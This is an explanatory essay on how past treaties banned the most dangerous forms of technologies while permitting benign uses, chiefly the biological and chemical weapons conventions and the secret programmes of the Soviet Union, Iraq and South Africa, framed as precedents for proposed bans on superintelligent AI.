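# Precedents for banning a technology's most dangerous form while permitting its benign uses

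## What it means to ban one form of a technology and allow the rest

Governments have often tried to ban the most dangerous form of a technology while leaving its other forms legal. One international treaty forbids biological weapons but allows vaccine research. Another bars most states from building nuclear weapons but lets them run reactors. Some countries allow scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days. The United States banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986 but kept most other firearms on sale. In each case, the question is whether a society can give up the most dangerous form and keep the useful ones.

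Some proposals for artificial intelligence depend on being able to ban one form of a technology and allow the rest. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants governments to prevent smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI and to encourage AI tools that stay under human control. He argues that societies can set such limits "as we have for nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons", and he also lists environmentally destructive processes, the bioengineering of humans and eugenics. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) but allow some AI work under international supervision.

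Aguirre's list of precedents is loose. A precedent helps the argument only if people banned one form of a technology and its useful forms survived. Nuclear technology has a banned form and a permitted form, with extensive law separating them. It is harder to say what the permitted form of eugenics would be.

It is hard to draw a line between the banned form of a technology and the permitted ones. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality, includes the objection that law cannot easily define, in computational terms, when a machine has become too much like a human mind. Lawmakers had similar difficulty with older technologies.

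### The basic terms

A technology is dual use if it serves both civilian and military ends, or both benign and harmful ones. For instance, a technique for spraying a bacterium that controls gypsy moths could also produce an aerosol of anthrax. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens give this example in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (2026) and trace the term in print to a 1993 debate about weapons of mass destruction. They object to later writers who treat "civilian and military" as if it meant "good and bad". A scanner that checks soldiers for brain damage after a blast is military, but few people would want to ban it.

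The prohibited class is the set of things or activities that a rule defines as banned. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, which covered less than the danger the drafters had in mind. Germany released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres, which was technically allowable, as Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

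A threshold is a measured quantity above which a rule bans or controls something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, classes uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235.

A bright line is a limit that anyone can apply without judgement, even if its exact position is partly arbitrary. The 14-day limit on embryo research is one, since a laboratory only has to count the days. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bright Line Rule*, lawmakers and judges tend to choose a bright line when making the decision simple matters more than weighing both sides. A threshold is a bright line only if people agree on how to take the measurement.

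A precursor is an ingredient or earlier step that a rule controls because nobody can make the banned thing without it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by its enforcement body, the OPCW, covers finished poisons and "any chemical reactant which takes part at any stage in the production" of one.

Conversion means turning a permitted item into a prohibited one. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days, whereas uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent would take 3 to 12 months. Both figures assume the state already has the necessary plants and has practised the process. When conversion takes days, inspectors have very little time to notice, so even a clearly defined ban gives little protection.

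### Total bans, licences and liability

A partial ban prohibits only some forms of a technology, while a total ban prohibits all of them. Canada banned all margarine for most of the years from 1886 to 1949. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg attributes this largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Because the ban covered all margarine, nobody had to decide which kinds were dangerous.

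*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) finds that complete bans on a weapon have generally had better compliance in wartime than rules that allow the weapon in some circumstances. Nearly all of these complete bans are still partial in the sense that matters here, because they prohibit a weapon without prohibiting the technology behind it. The ban on chemical weapons, for example, applies in every circumstance but does not extend to chemistry in general. The arms treaties that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 did not try to stop the spread of the underlying science. The paper places bans on land mines and cluster munitions in the same group, under which states keep access to the technology but may not develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. The finding therefore supports a ban with no exceptions inside the prohibited class, however much is permitted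 outside it.

Unlike a ban, a licensing system keeps the whole technology legal in principle but requires people to get permission before they use it. The European Union's rules on dual-use exports work this way. According to *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, an exporter must tell the authorities who will use the item, in which country and for what purpose. An individual authorisation then lasts for up to two years. Officials can approve an item for one buyer and refuse it for another, whereas a ban leaves no room for such case-by-case decisions. Governments often combine the two by banning the most dangerous form of a technology and licensing those closely related to it.

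Under liability, the law makes people pay for the harm they cause instead of forbidding anything in advance. Some activities carry strict liability, which means the injured party does not have to prove carelessness. Aguirre's examples are the transport of explosives, gasoline and radioactive waste. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or advance regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

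A company's ability to pay for the damage it causes matters most for the technologies that people want to ban. Take a company worth $10 million whose work carries a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. The gap between the expected harm and the company's expected loss widens as the possible harm grows. Liability offers almost no protection against a harm that could kill most of the people entitled to sue, which is the main argument for a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

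### Five ways of drawing the line

Lawmakers who want to ban one form of a technology can define that form by its purpose, quantity, design or predicted result, or by a time limit. The definition they choose determines what an inspector or a court has to find out.

A ban based on purpose makes the same material legal or illegal depending on its intended use. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research. This approach has the advantage of staying current, because the treaty already covers poisons that have not been invented yet. States similarly banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but set no limit on laser power, so they did not have to guess how lasers would develop. Lamberth and Scharre judge that ban a success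 so far, although Sandberg points out that weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors may partly get around it. Purpose is hard to prove, however, because intentions leave little trace until somebody acts on them.

Quantity is far easier to prove than intent. An inspector with the right instruments can measure the enrichment of uranium without knowing what the owner plans to do with it. But danger rarely begins exactly at the legal threshold. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the figure rises to 75 kilograms, so material below that mark can still be dangerous in larger amounts. An owner can also stop just short of a threshold and remain legal, and better methods can make a previously safe amount dangerous.

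Lawmakers can define the banned form of a technology by its design features. US law, for example, separates machine guns from other firearms by how they fire. Examining the object settles many disputes, but manufacturers can change whichever feature the law mentions.

Research poses a different problem, because a dangerous result may not exist until the experiment is over. Rules for research therefore separate dangerous work from benign work by its predicted results. *Defusing the legal and ethical minefield of epigenetic applications in the military* reports that the US National Academies define dual-use research in the life sciences as work that "can reasonably be anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or national security. Someone has to make that prediction before there is any evidence, and the people who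 know most about the work are often the ones who want to do it.

A time limit lets an activity go ahead until a set point and then requires it to stop. It is the easiest of these lines to check, but it makes sense only where the thing people object to appears on a fairly predictable schedule, as it does in a developing embryo but in few technologies.

Actual rules mix these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines the banned class by purpose and uses quantities to make the ban possible to police. The "types and quantities" of a chemical must fit the purpose its owner claims, so a very large stock of a chemical with little peaceful use counts as evidence of intent. The convention's definition of a production facility also leaves out plants with a capacity below one tonne a year.

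### How to tell whether a line held

A ban can look successful for reasons unrelated to the line it draws between banned and permitted forms. Three tests together guard against wrongly crediting that line: the banned form stayed rare among those able to make it, the permitted uses continued, and nobody had to keep fixing the definition.

The first test uses the word "rare" because a standard of zero would fail every case and so couldn't separate successful bans from failed ones. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as a success when it restrains what states do, and they note that few agreements have had no violations at all. Sandberg surveyed attempts to stop activities ranging from file sharing to human cloning and concluded that "none of the bans have been watertight."

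The phrase "among those able to make it" is needed because if nobody can make a technology, its absence doesn't show that a ban worked. It can be hard to tell whether a ban or technical difficulty explains the absence, as with hostile weather modification, which a 1977 convention bans. Sandberg puts it among the more successful bans, but adds that cloud seeding in the Vietnam War was unreliable and that militarily useful weather control still does not exist. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts it as a case in which treaties ended real programmes. Both may be right, because a treaty can end a real programme that was unlikely to succeed anyway. That would be weak evidence that a ban can stop a technology that works.

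Maas also warns that when a state gives up a weapon because of its risks or its treaty commitments, people looking back tend to assume that the weapon was never viable. He counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. States abandoned most of them, and it is implausible that they always did so because nuclear weapons were not viable.

A ban that holds deserves more credit if someone had both the means and a strong motive to break it. Sandberg thinks the restrictions on human reproductive cloning succeeded simply because demand was very low. Aguirre concedes that the record "isn't great" on preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

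The second test is whether the permitted uses continue, since allowing them is the one thing that distinguishes a partial ban from a total one. By Sandberg's account, decades of enforcing drug prohibition have left the production and use of recreational drugs widespread, while scientific research on them fell drastically and has only begun to recover for psychedelics. Researchers work in the open and depend on funding and permission, so a ban can deter them long before it deters smugglers.

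The third test is whether the definition holds up when people try to get around it. When Congress banned certain semiautomatic rifles in 1994, the law named specific models and also covered copies of them. According to *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?* (2021), manufacturers quickly brought out minor variations on the named guns. Chemists have done much the same with designer drugs, changing a molecule until it no longer matches the legal description. It is a bad sign when a legislature repeatedly has to close loopholes that people have already used. Planned revisions, such as the EU's periodic amendments to its list of controlled exports, don't raise the same concern.

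A rule can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose a country bans drones that can lift more than 20 kilograms, because they could carry bombs, and allows lighter ones for surveying crops. Customs officers cannot tell by looking how much a drone can lift, so they hold every shipment for months. Five years later, heavy drones are almost unknown, even though several local firms could build and sell them, and parliament has never had to change the definition. But farmers have given up on drones and gone back to walking their fields, so the rule is in effect the total ban the country meant to avoid.

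## Bans defined by purpose in the biological and chemical weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Hospitals, farms and factories need many of the materials that could go into such weapons, so both treaties ban the materials by purpose rather than outright. Only the chemical treaty adds lists of substances and an inspectorate, so comparing the two gives some idea of how well a ban defined by purpose works without them.

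### Article I, clause by clause

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise "never in any circumstances" to do what Article I forbids. Many states had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germs in war, while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an introduction to the treaty for the United Nations, reads the phrase as giving up that right, even for a country that has been attacked with germs.

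The biological weapons treaty forbids states to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the banned items. The list omits "use", but the members closed that gap in a 1996 declaration, quoted in Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, that any use without a peaceful purpose is effectively a violation. The list also omits "research", so scientists may study a dangerous germ, and the treaty does not define the point at which study becomes development.

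The article applies to biological agents and to toxins (poisons of the kind that living things make) "whatever their origin or method of production". It does not list specific agents or toxins, and it covers synthetic toxins as well as organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972.

The next clause keeps the article from banning most of microbiology by limiting the prohibition to agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" in disease prevention, protection or other peaceful work. Tuzmukhamedov takes prevention and protection to include vaccines, antidotes, protective clothing and filters. The treaty never defines "peaceful". Type and quantity are separate tests, and a laboratory has to pass both. A team working on a plague vaccine can justify keeping plague bacteria, but not in quantities far beyond what the work requires.

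A second paragraph bans any weapon or delivery device "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for other hostile purposes. It has no exception for protective work, and that omission caused trouble in 2001.

### The general purpose criterion

Lawyers call this kind of test a general purpose criterion. It bans materials according to their intended use, without listing them. An official applying it therefore has to find out why somebody has a substance, rather than check whether the substance is on a list.

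Botulinum toxin shows why the drafters did not want to rely on a list of banned substances. It is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject small doses of it to treat muscle spasms. A list that included it would have needed exemptions for clinics, the companies that supply them, and the laboratories that test the product. The criterion allows all of these uses without exemptions and prohibits making the toxin to kill people.

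Tear gas is a more awkward example because governments openly use it for both permitted and prohibited purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use it for riot control but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent also meets the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, so the purpose test applies to it as it does to any other. Under that test, tear gas is a chemical weapon when used as a method of warfare.

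### How the chemical treaty adds lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from the same criterion and adds three lists, called schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains what each one contains. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no uses outside weapons. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have peaceful uses in smaller quantities, and Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry uses widely. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because factories need it to make plastics. Each schedule covers both poisons and their precursors.

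The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list chemicals that governments must report even when the use is peaceful, and that inspectors routinely check. In the OPCW's text of Article II, these chemicals are identified "for the application of verification measures". The ban itself depends on purpose, so a chemical on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. A laboratory may legally use even a Schedule 1 chemical to test gas masks.

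The treaty sets its strictest requirements for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may run a single small-scale facility for making them and must describe it to the OPCW in detail. It must also report other laboratories that handle these chemicals for protective, medical or research purposes, and declare each year what they plan to do. Inspectors then visit the sites. Research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year in total are exempt from these requirements. The treaty also limits each country's total holding of Schedule 1 chemicals to one tonne.

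These rules make the purpose test much easier to enforce. If inspectors find an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical, they don't have to work out what the owner meant to do with it, because failing to declare it is already a breach. This advantage is limited to the chemicals on the lists.

Members of the chemical weapons treaty can also demand a challenge inspection of any site they suspect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice and that the suspected state cannot refuse it. The biological weapons treaty has no similar inspections, but a member with a complaint can consult the accused state or go to the UN Security Council.

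### Novichok: banned but not listed

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in a secret Cold War programme. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the treaty negotiations. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting other states to a new class of poison. So the schedules omitted Novichoks when the convention opened for signature in 1993. If the convention had defined chemical weapons only by its schedules, a state could have stockpiled these agents legally for the treaty's first 23 years.

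In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent. That summer Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with Skripal, died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same kind of nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. Novichoks were not then listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but this gave nobody a legal defence, because attempted murder is not a purpose the treaty permits.

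The name of the poison was legally irrelevant. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) notes that in its report on the attack, the OPCW matched the chemical to Britain's finding by its molecular structure and never called it a Novichok. The word does not appear in the amended schedules either.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed amending the schedules in October 2018, as recorded in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and Russia followed with a rival proposal. Russia then objected to the first proposal, which sent both to the full conference of members. After Russia dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its own text, the conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, 20 months after the attack. The changes, the first ever made to the schedules, took effect in June 2020.

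The amendment brought Novichoks under the Schedule 1 reporting and inspection rules, but states did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. Costanzi and Koblentz also pointed to related agents that the new entries still did not cover.

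Novichok is strong evidence that a purpose test does not go out of date, but weaker evidence that it protects anyone. The treaty's definition covered these agents from the day the treaty took effect, while the lists lagged behind and remain incomplete. For two decades the agents were illegal, and any state that held them as weapons had to declare them. Britain accused Russia of having failed for years to declare its development programmes. During those two decades, the Schedule 1 reporting duties did not apply to laboratories that handled Novichoks, and inspectors had no routine way to look for the agents. Kelle recommended that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, so that nobody would assume the ban covered only the chemicals in the schedules, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

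### What an inspector cannot see

A purpose test depends on proving intent, and a second poisoning case shows how hard that is even when the poison itself is known.

In February 2026 Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a frog toxin, in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaching both the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia called the charge absurd and argued that the chemical convention does not cover epibatidine. Russia's representative said that toxins fall only under the biological convention.

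The wording gives Russia little support. The chemical treaty covers any chemical that can kill through its action on life processes, regardless of origin, and its Schedule 1 includes two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. But Russia had a practical reason to prefer the biological treaty. That treaty has no inspectors, and a formal complaint would go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

The chemical treaty might not have produced proof either. No member has ever used its procedure for demanding an inspection on another member's territory, and inspectors looking for a small amount of poison would have no factory to find. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that somebody had probably made the epibatidine in an ordinary laboratory and could have removed the traces before inspectors arrived.

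### Defensive research

Under Article I, an army laboratory may grow a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, because the bacteria have a protective use that justifies the quantity. A government planning an anthrax attack might do the same work to protect its own troops. The encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* lists this blurring of defensive and offensive research as a disadvantage of judging by intent.

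Inspectors can infer less from the quantity of a biological agent than from that of a chemical, because bacteria multiply. A government can keep a small culture for years and grow a large stock only when it decides to use one, so an inspector who finds a small collection learns very little about what its owner could have a few months later.

In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on secret American projects that went well beyond vaccine tests. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without live germs to learn how the weapon would perform. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and had run it with harmless bacteria. It also planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against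 it.

The Bush administration said that all of this work was defensive and that the treaty allowed it. The treaty's text supports a reasonable defence of the anthrax work, since testing a vaccine is a protective purpose and requires only a small amount of the strain. The objection is that the scientists would have had to create a more dangerous organism first, and any government could give the same justification for doing so.

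The bomblet was harder to justify because the paragraph of Article I on weapons has no exception for protective purposes. Critics could argue that a bomb is illegal whatever its builders want to learn from it. The government answered that the paragraph covers only weapons "designed" for hostile purposes, and that a copy built to study a threat is not. Officials in the previous administration had disagreed about whether the project was legal. The text can support either reading, and the treaty provides no body to choose between them.

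Secrecy weakened the American position. Since 1986 members of the biological treaty have been politically bound to exchange information about their defence programmes, and critics complained that the United States had left these projects out. A foreign government that learned of them from a newspaper could not tell a defensive project from the early stages of a weapon, and might reasonably have started a similar project of its own.

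A culture's purpose can also change while the culture stays the same. In the weeks after the *Times* report, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory and that the spores came from a flask kept there for vaccine research. A National Academies panel found that the genetic evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, one employee turned a legal stock into a weapon without his government intending it.

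The chemical treaty handles defensive work better than the biological treaty, mainly because it relies less on trust. It restricts protective purposes to those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals" and chemical weapons, and requires states to report their protective work with Schedule 1 chemicals. That work is also subject to inspection and limits on the amount of material, though a government could still lie about its reasons.

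### Membership, destruction and use

Almost every country has joined both treaties. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 members. The encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* lists eight states that are not members, including Israel, Egypt and Syria. The chemical treaty has 193 members.

The chemical treaty required members to destroy their weapons within 10 years of its taking effect, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. That deadline fell in 2007, and the countries with the largest stockpiles missed it by years. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed under OPCW supervision to about 72,000 tonnes. That total covers the stockpiles members had declared, but excludes most of the munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Global Times' *China urges Japan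 to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports China's complaint in November 2026 that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying them.

A state can keep chemical weapons by not declaring them, as Syria did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and within a year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons, as Koblentz recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). Inspectors got real help from the Syrian government only after Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found a hidden cache that included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The treaty's members restored Syria's voting rights in July. The OPCW certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed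 its declared stockpile, but The Insider quotes the British government as saying that Russia plainly kept some weapons.

No comparable total exists for biological weapons because the biological treaty has no organisation to count them. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme while it was a member, and Iraq had one too. Negotiators later tried and failed to add a verification protocol. Confirmed military use of biological weapons has been very rare since 1975, but the treaty is only part of the reason. The weapons act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, so most armies had limited reason to want them.

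The Soviet programme and the Syrian attacks were violations on any reading of the treaties, and the governments responsible denied them instead of claiming a loophole, so neither case exposed a flaw in the definitions. As of January 2021 members had never amended the biological treaty, and the changes to the chemical treaty have been to its schedules. Vaccine makers and the chemical industry have carried on with their work. The purpose test has therefore done well in two respects, since its definition has lasted and permitted uses have survived. The rarity of the banned weapons depended much more on what inspectors could check than on the purpose test.

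## Secret weapons programmes inside permitted civilian industry

A ban that permits civilian industry still gives a cheating government access to much of what it needs. Any country with a drug industry already trains microbiologists, builds laboratories and imports equipment for legitimate reasons. A secret weapons programme can hire the same people and buy from the same suppliers, so an outsider who spots a new laboratory can't tell from that alone what it is for. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all hid biological weapons programmes behind civilian work of this kind.

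### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that, according to one of its scientists, military commanders considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits its revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side. Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering and probably concluded that the leadership would fund this only as weapons work. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he complained that the party would refuse money for ten drugs but give full support to one weapon.

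In 1971 a top-secret Soviet edict gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. The Soviet government was already doing what the Biological Weapons Convention forbade when it signed the treaty in April 1972. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Because the country really was building a civilian biotechnology sector, Biopreparat's new institutes had a believable explanation.

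Biopreparat was officially a state pharmaceutical agency, and it did make medicines and vaccines alongside its weapons work. Kanatjan Alibekov, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, later moved to the United States and wrote the memoir *Biohazard* as Ken Alibek. The memoir describes more than 40 sites across Russia and Kazakhstan, and a wider programme that involved the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB. Estimates of Biopreparat's staff run to 30,000 or more. The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest and most sophisticated any country has run, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas.

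Civilian industry also made it hard for an honest country to prove that it had no weapons programme. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in August 1972 it let a Soviet team led by the health minister visit former weapons facilities that it was turning into cancer laboratories. The minister complained that the visit was superficial, and KGB officers kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme still existed. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet story was that the United States had moved the work into universities and private companies. The story was false, but it was close to what the Soviet Union itself was doing.

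### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found credible because people do catch anthrax from infected livestock. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980 and got the same answer. The Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no right to send inspectors, so the argument went on for more than a decade.

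The anthrax had come from a military institute in a closed compound. Officially the institute researched military hygiene, but it mainly produced germs for weapons. After an accident there, the wind carried spores over parts of the city and six villages outside it. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. That year the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, which bad meat could not explain.

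The Sverdlovsk outbreak nearly exposed the programme, but it drew attention to an army site and left Biopreparat's cover intact. In response, the Soviet government closed the production plant there and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat ran a complex that passed for a civilian industrial plant.

### Defectors and the trilateral inspections

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, became the first defector from the programme when he fled to Britain during a trip to France. He told British and American intelligence officers that the pharmaceutical agency was a cover for a biological weapons programme. Their governments pressed Moscow in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts insisted that the work was civilian. The visitors were unconvinced but had no proof they could publish.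 Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. That year Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme and publicly admitted that it had violated the treaty.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. Western teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Those Russian visits left American drug makers wary of any inspection scheme. The three governments had planned to inspect military sites next but could not agree on the terms, and the process died out in the mid-1990s without Western inspectors ever entering Russia's military biological institutes.

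Those institutes are still closed to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin Russian officials again claim that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. In an earlier article, Zilinskas pointed out that the scientists' testimony covers only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme. The larger part, under the Ministry of Defence, remains unknown. Outsiders therefore know most about the part hidden in civilian industry. Civilian cover gave the Soviet government a good explanation for what outsiders could see, but it did not shut them out the way an army base did. The scientists in the civilian part met foreigners, went on business trips and in a few cases defected.

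### Al Hakam

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms required it to give up biological weapons and to accept inspectors from a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, who had the right to go almost anywhere. In April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons. It described a plant at Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, as a factory growing microbial protein for animal feed.

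Iraq built Al Hakam to make biological weapons and ran it before the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition did not know what the plant was and never bombed it. UNSCOM's inspectors visited in 1991 and doubted Iraq's claim that it made animal feed. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some of the plant's design features were unnecessary for that purpose. But building a factory to a higher standard than it needed was not prohibited, and for more than three years the inspectors could not disprove Iraq's claim.

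The breakthrough came in late 1994, when inspectors learned from import records that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported 39 tonnes of culture medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, for the Ministry of Health. Iraq said hospitals needed it to diagnose disease. Hospitals do use culture medium, but Iraq's used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted almost two centuries. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Inspectors were finally able to use the convention's test of "types and quantities" to detect a suspicious import because they had the power to ask for invoices and compare them with the stock in the storerooms.

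On 1 July 1995 the accounting forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents, though it denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. The first admission came a month before Kamel defected, although people often credit him with exposing the programme. UNSCOM had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996.

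The same accounting later misled people. In January 1999 the UN inspectors reported that they still could not verify Iraq's biological declaration and had no firm basis for a material balance, a tally of everything Iraq had acquired, used and destroyed. Many governments took the gaps as a sign of hidden weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American-led search teams found no biological stockpile, and Iraq appeared to have destroyed its weapons in 1991 without keeping records that could prove it. The culture medium missing in 1994 had pointed to a real programme, while the gaps in 2003 reflected poor records and earlier lies, but nobody could distinguish the two cases using the accounts alone.

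### South Africa's front companies

South Africa joined the convention in 1975 and in 1981 began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme far smaller than Biopreparat. Its army set up its own companies rather than taking over part of an existing industry, as the Soviet Union had. One of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, passed for a private research firm but depended on military money.

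A front company with one real customer leaves a financial trail, and South African investigators were looking into Project Coast's finances by the early 1990s. In 1997 police arrested Wouter Basson, the army doctor who had led the programme, on drug charges and found trunks of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, held public hearings on the project in 1998. Apartheid had ended by then, and the new government had little reason to protect the old one's secrets. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

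### What gave the programmes away

These three programmes came to light through insiders, import records, an accident and a change of government, rather than through the convention's own procedures. The Soviet Union took part in the members' yearly information exchange without revealing its offensive programme. In 1991 Iraq agreed to supply the same kind of information and used it to repeat the animal-feed story.

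Even senior Soviet officials often knew nothing about the biological weapons programme. Zilinskas describes a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, based on interviews with senior military planners between 1990 and 1993, that never uses the word "biological". Some of those planners probably had no idea that the weapons existed, because the government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons. The treaty did not stop the programme, but by making biological weapons illegal it gave Soviet leaders a reason to hide it from their own officials.

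The 1991 visits to Biopreparat and the early inspections of Al Hakam raised suspicions but did not resolve them. Declarations and visits can still be useful. When a government declares that a plant makes animal feed, it makes a claim that inspectors can test against the building, the staff and the orders. Iraq's claim that it had imported growth medium for hospitals failed because inspectors could check how much the hospitals used. But the inspectors in Iraq could keep coming back and demand documents, and Iraq had accepted those powers only because it had lost a war. No country has agreed to anything similar for its biological industry in peacetime.

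These cases are also limited as evidence because they include only the programmes that came to light. Nobody can say which kind of inspection would have found a programme that is still secret, or how many governments decided against a programme for fear that a scientist would defect.

### Why the verification protocol failed in 2001

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq persuaded many members that the convention needed inspectors. In 1994 they set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would provide inspectors. After two years of talks, a working text from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have given each state 60 days to submit an initial declaration, but the number of days, the organisation that would receive it and even the word "verification" were still in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed.

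By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete compromise text. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would send staff on routine visits to encourage accurate declarations, and members could request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

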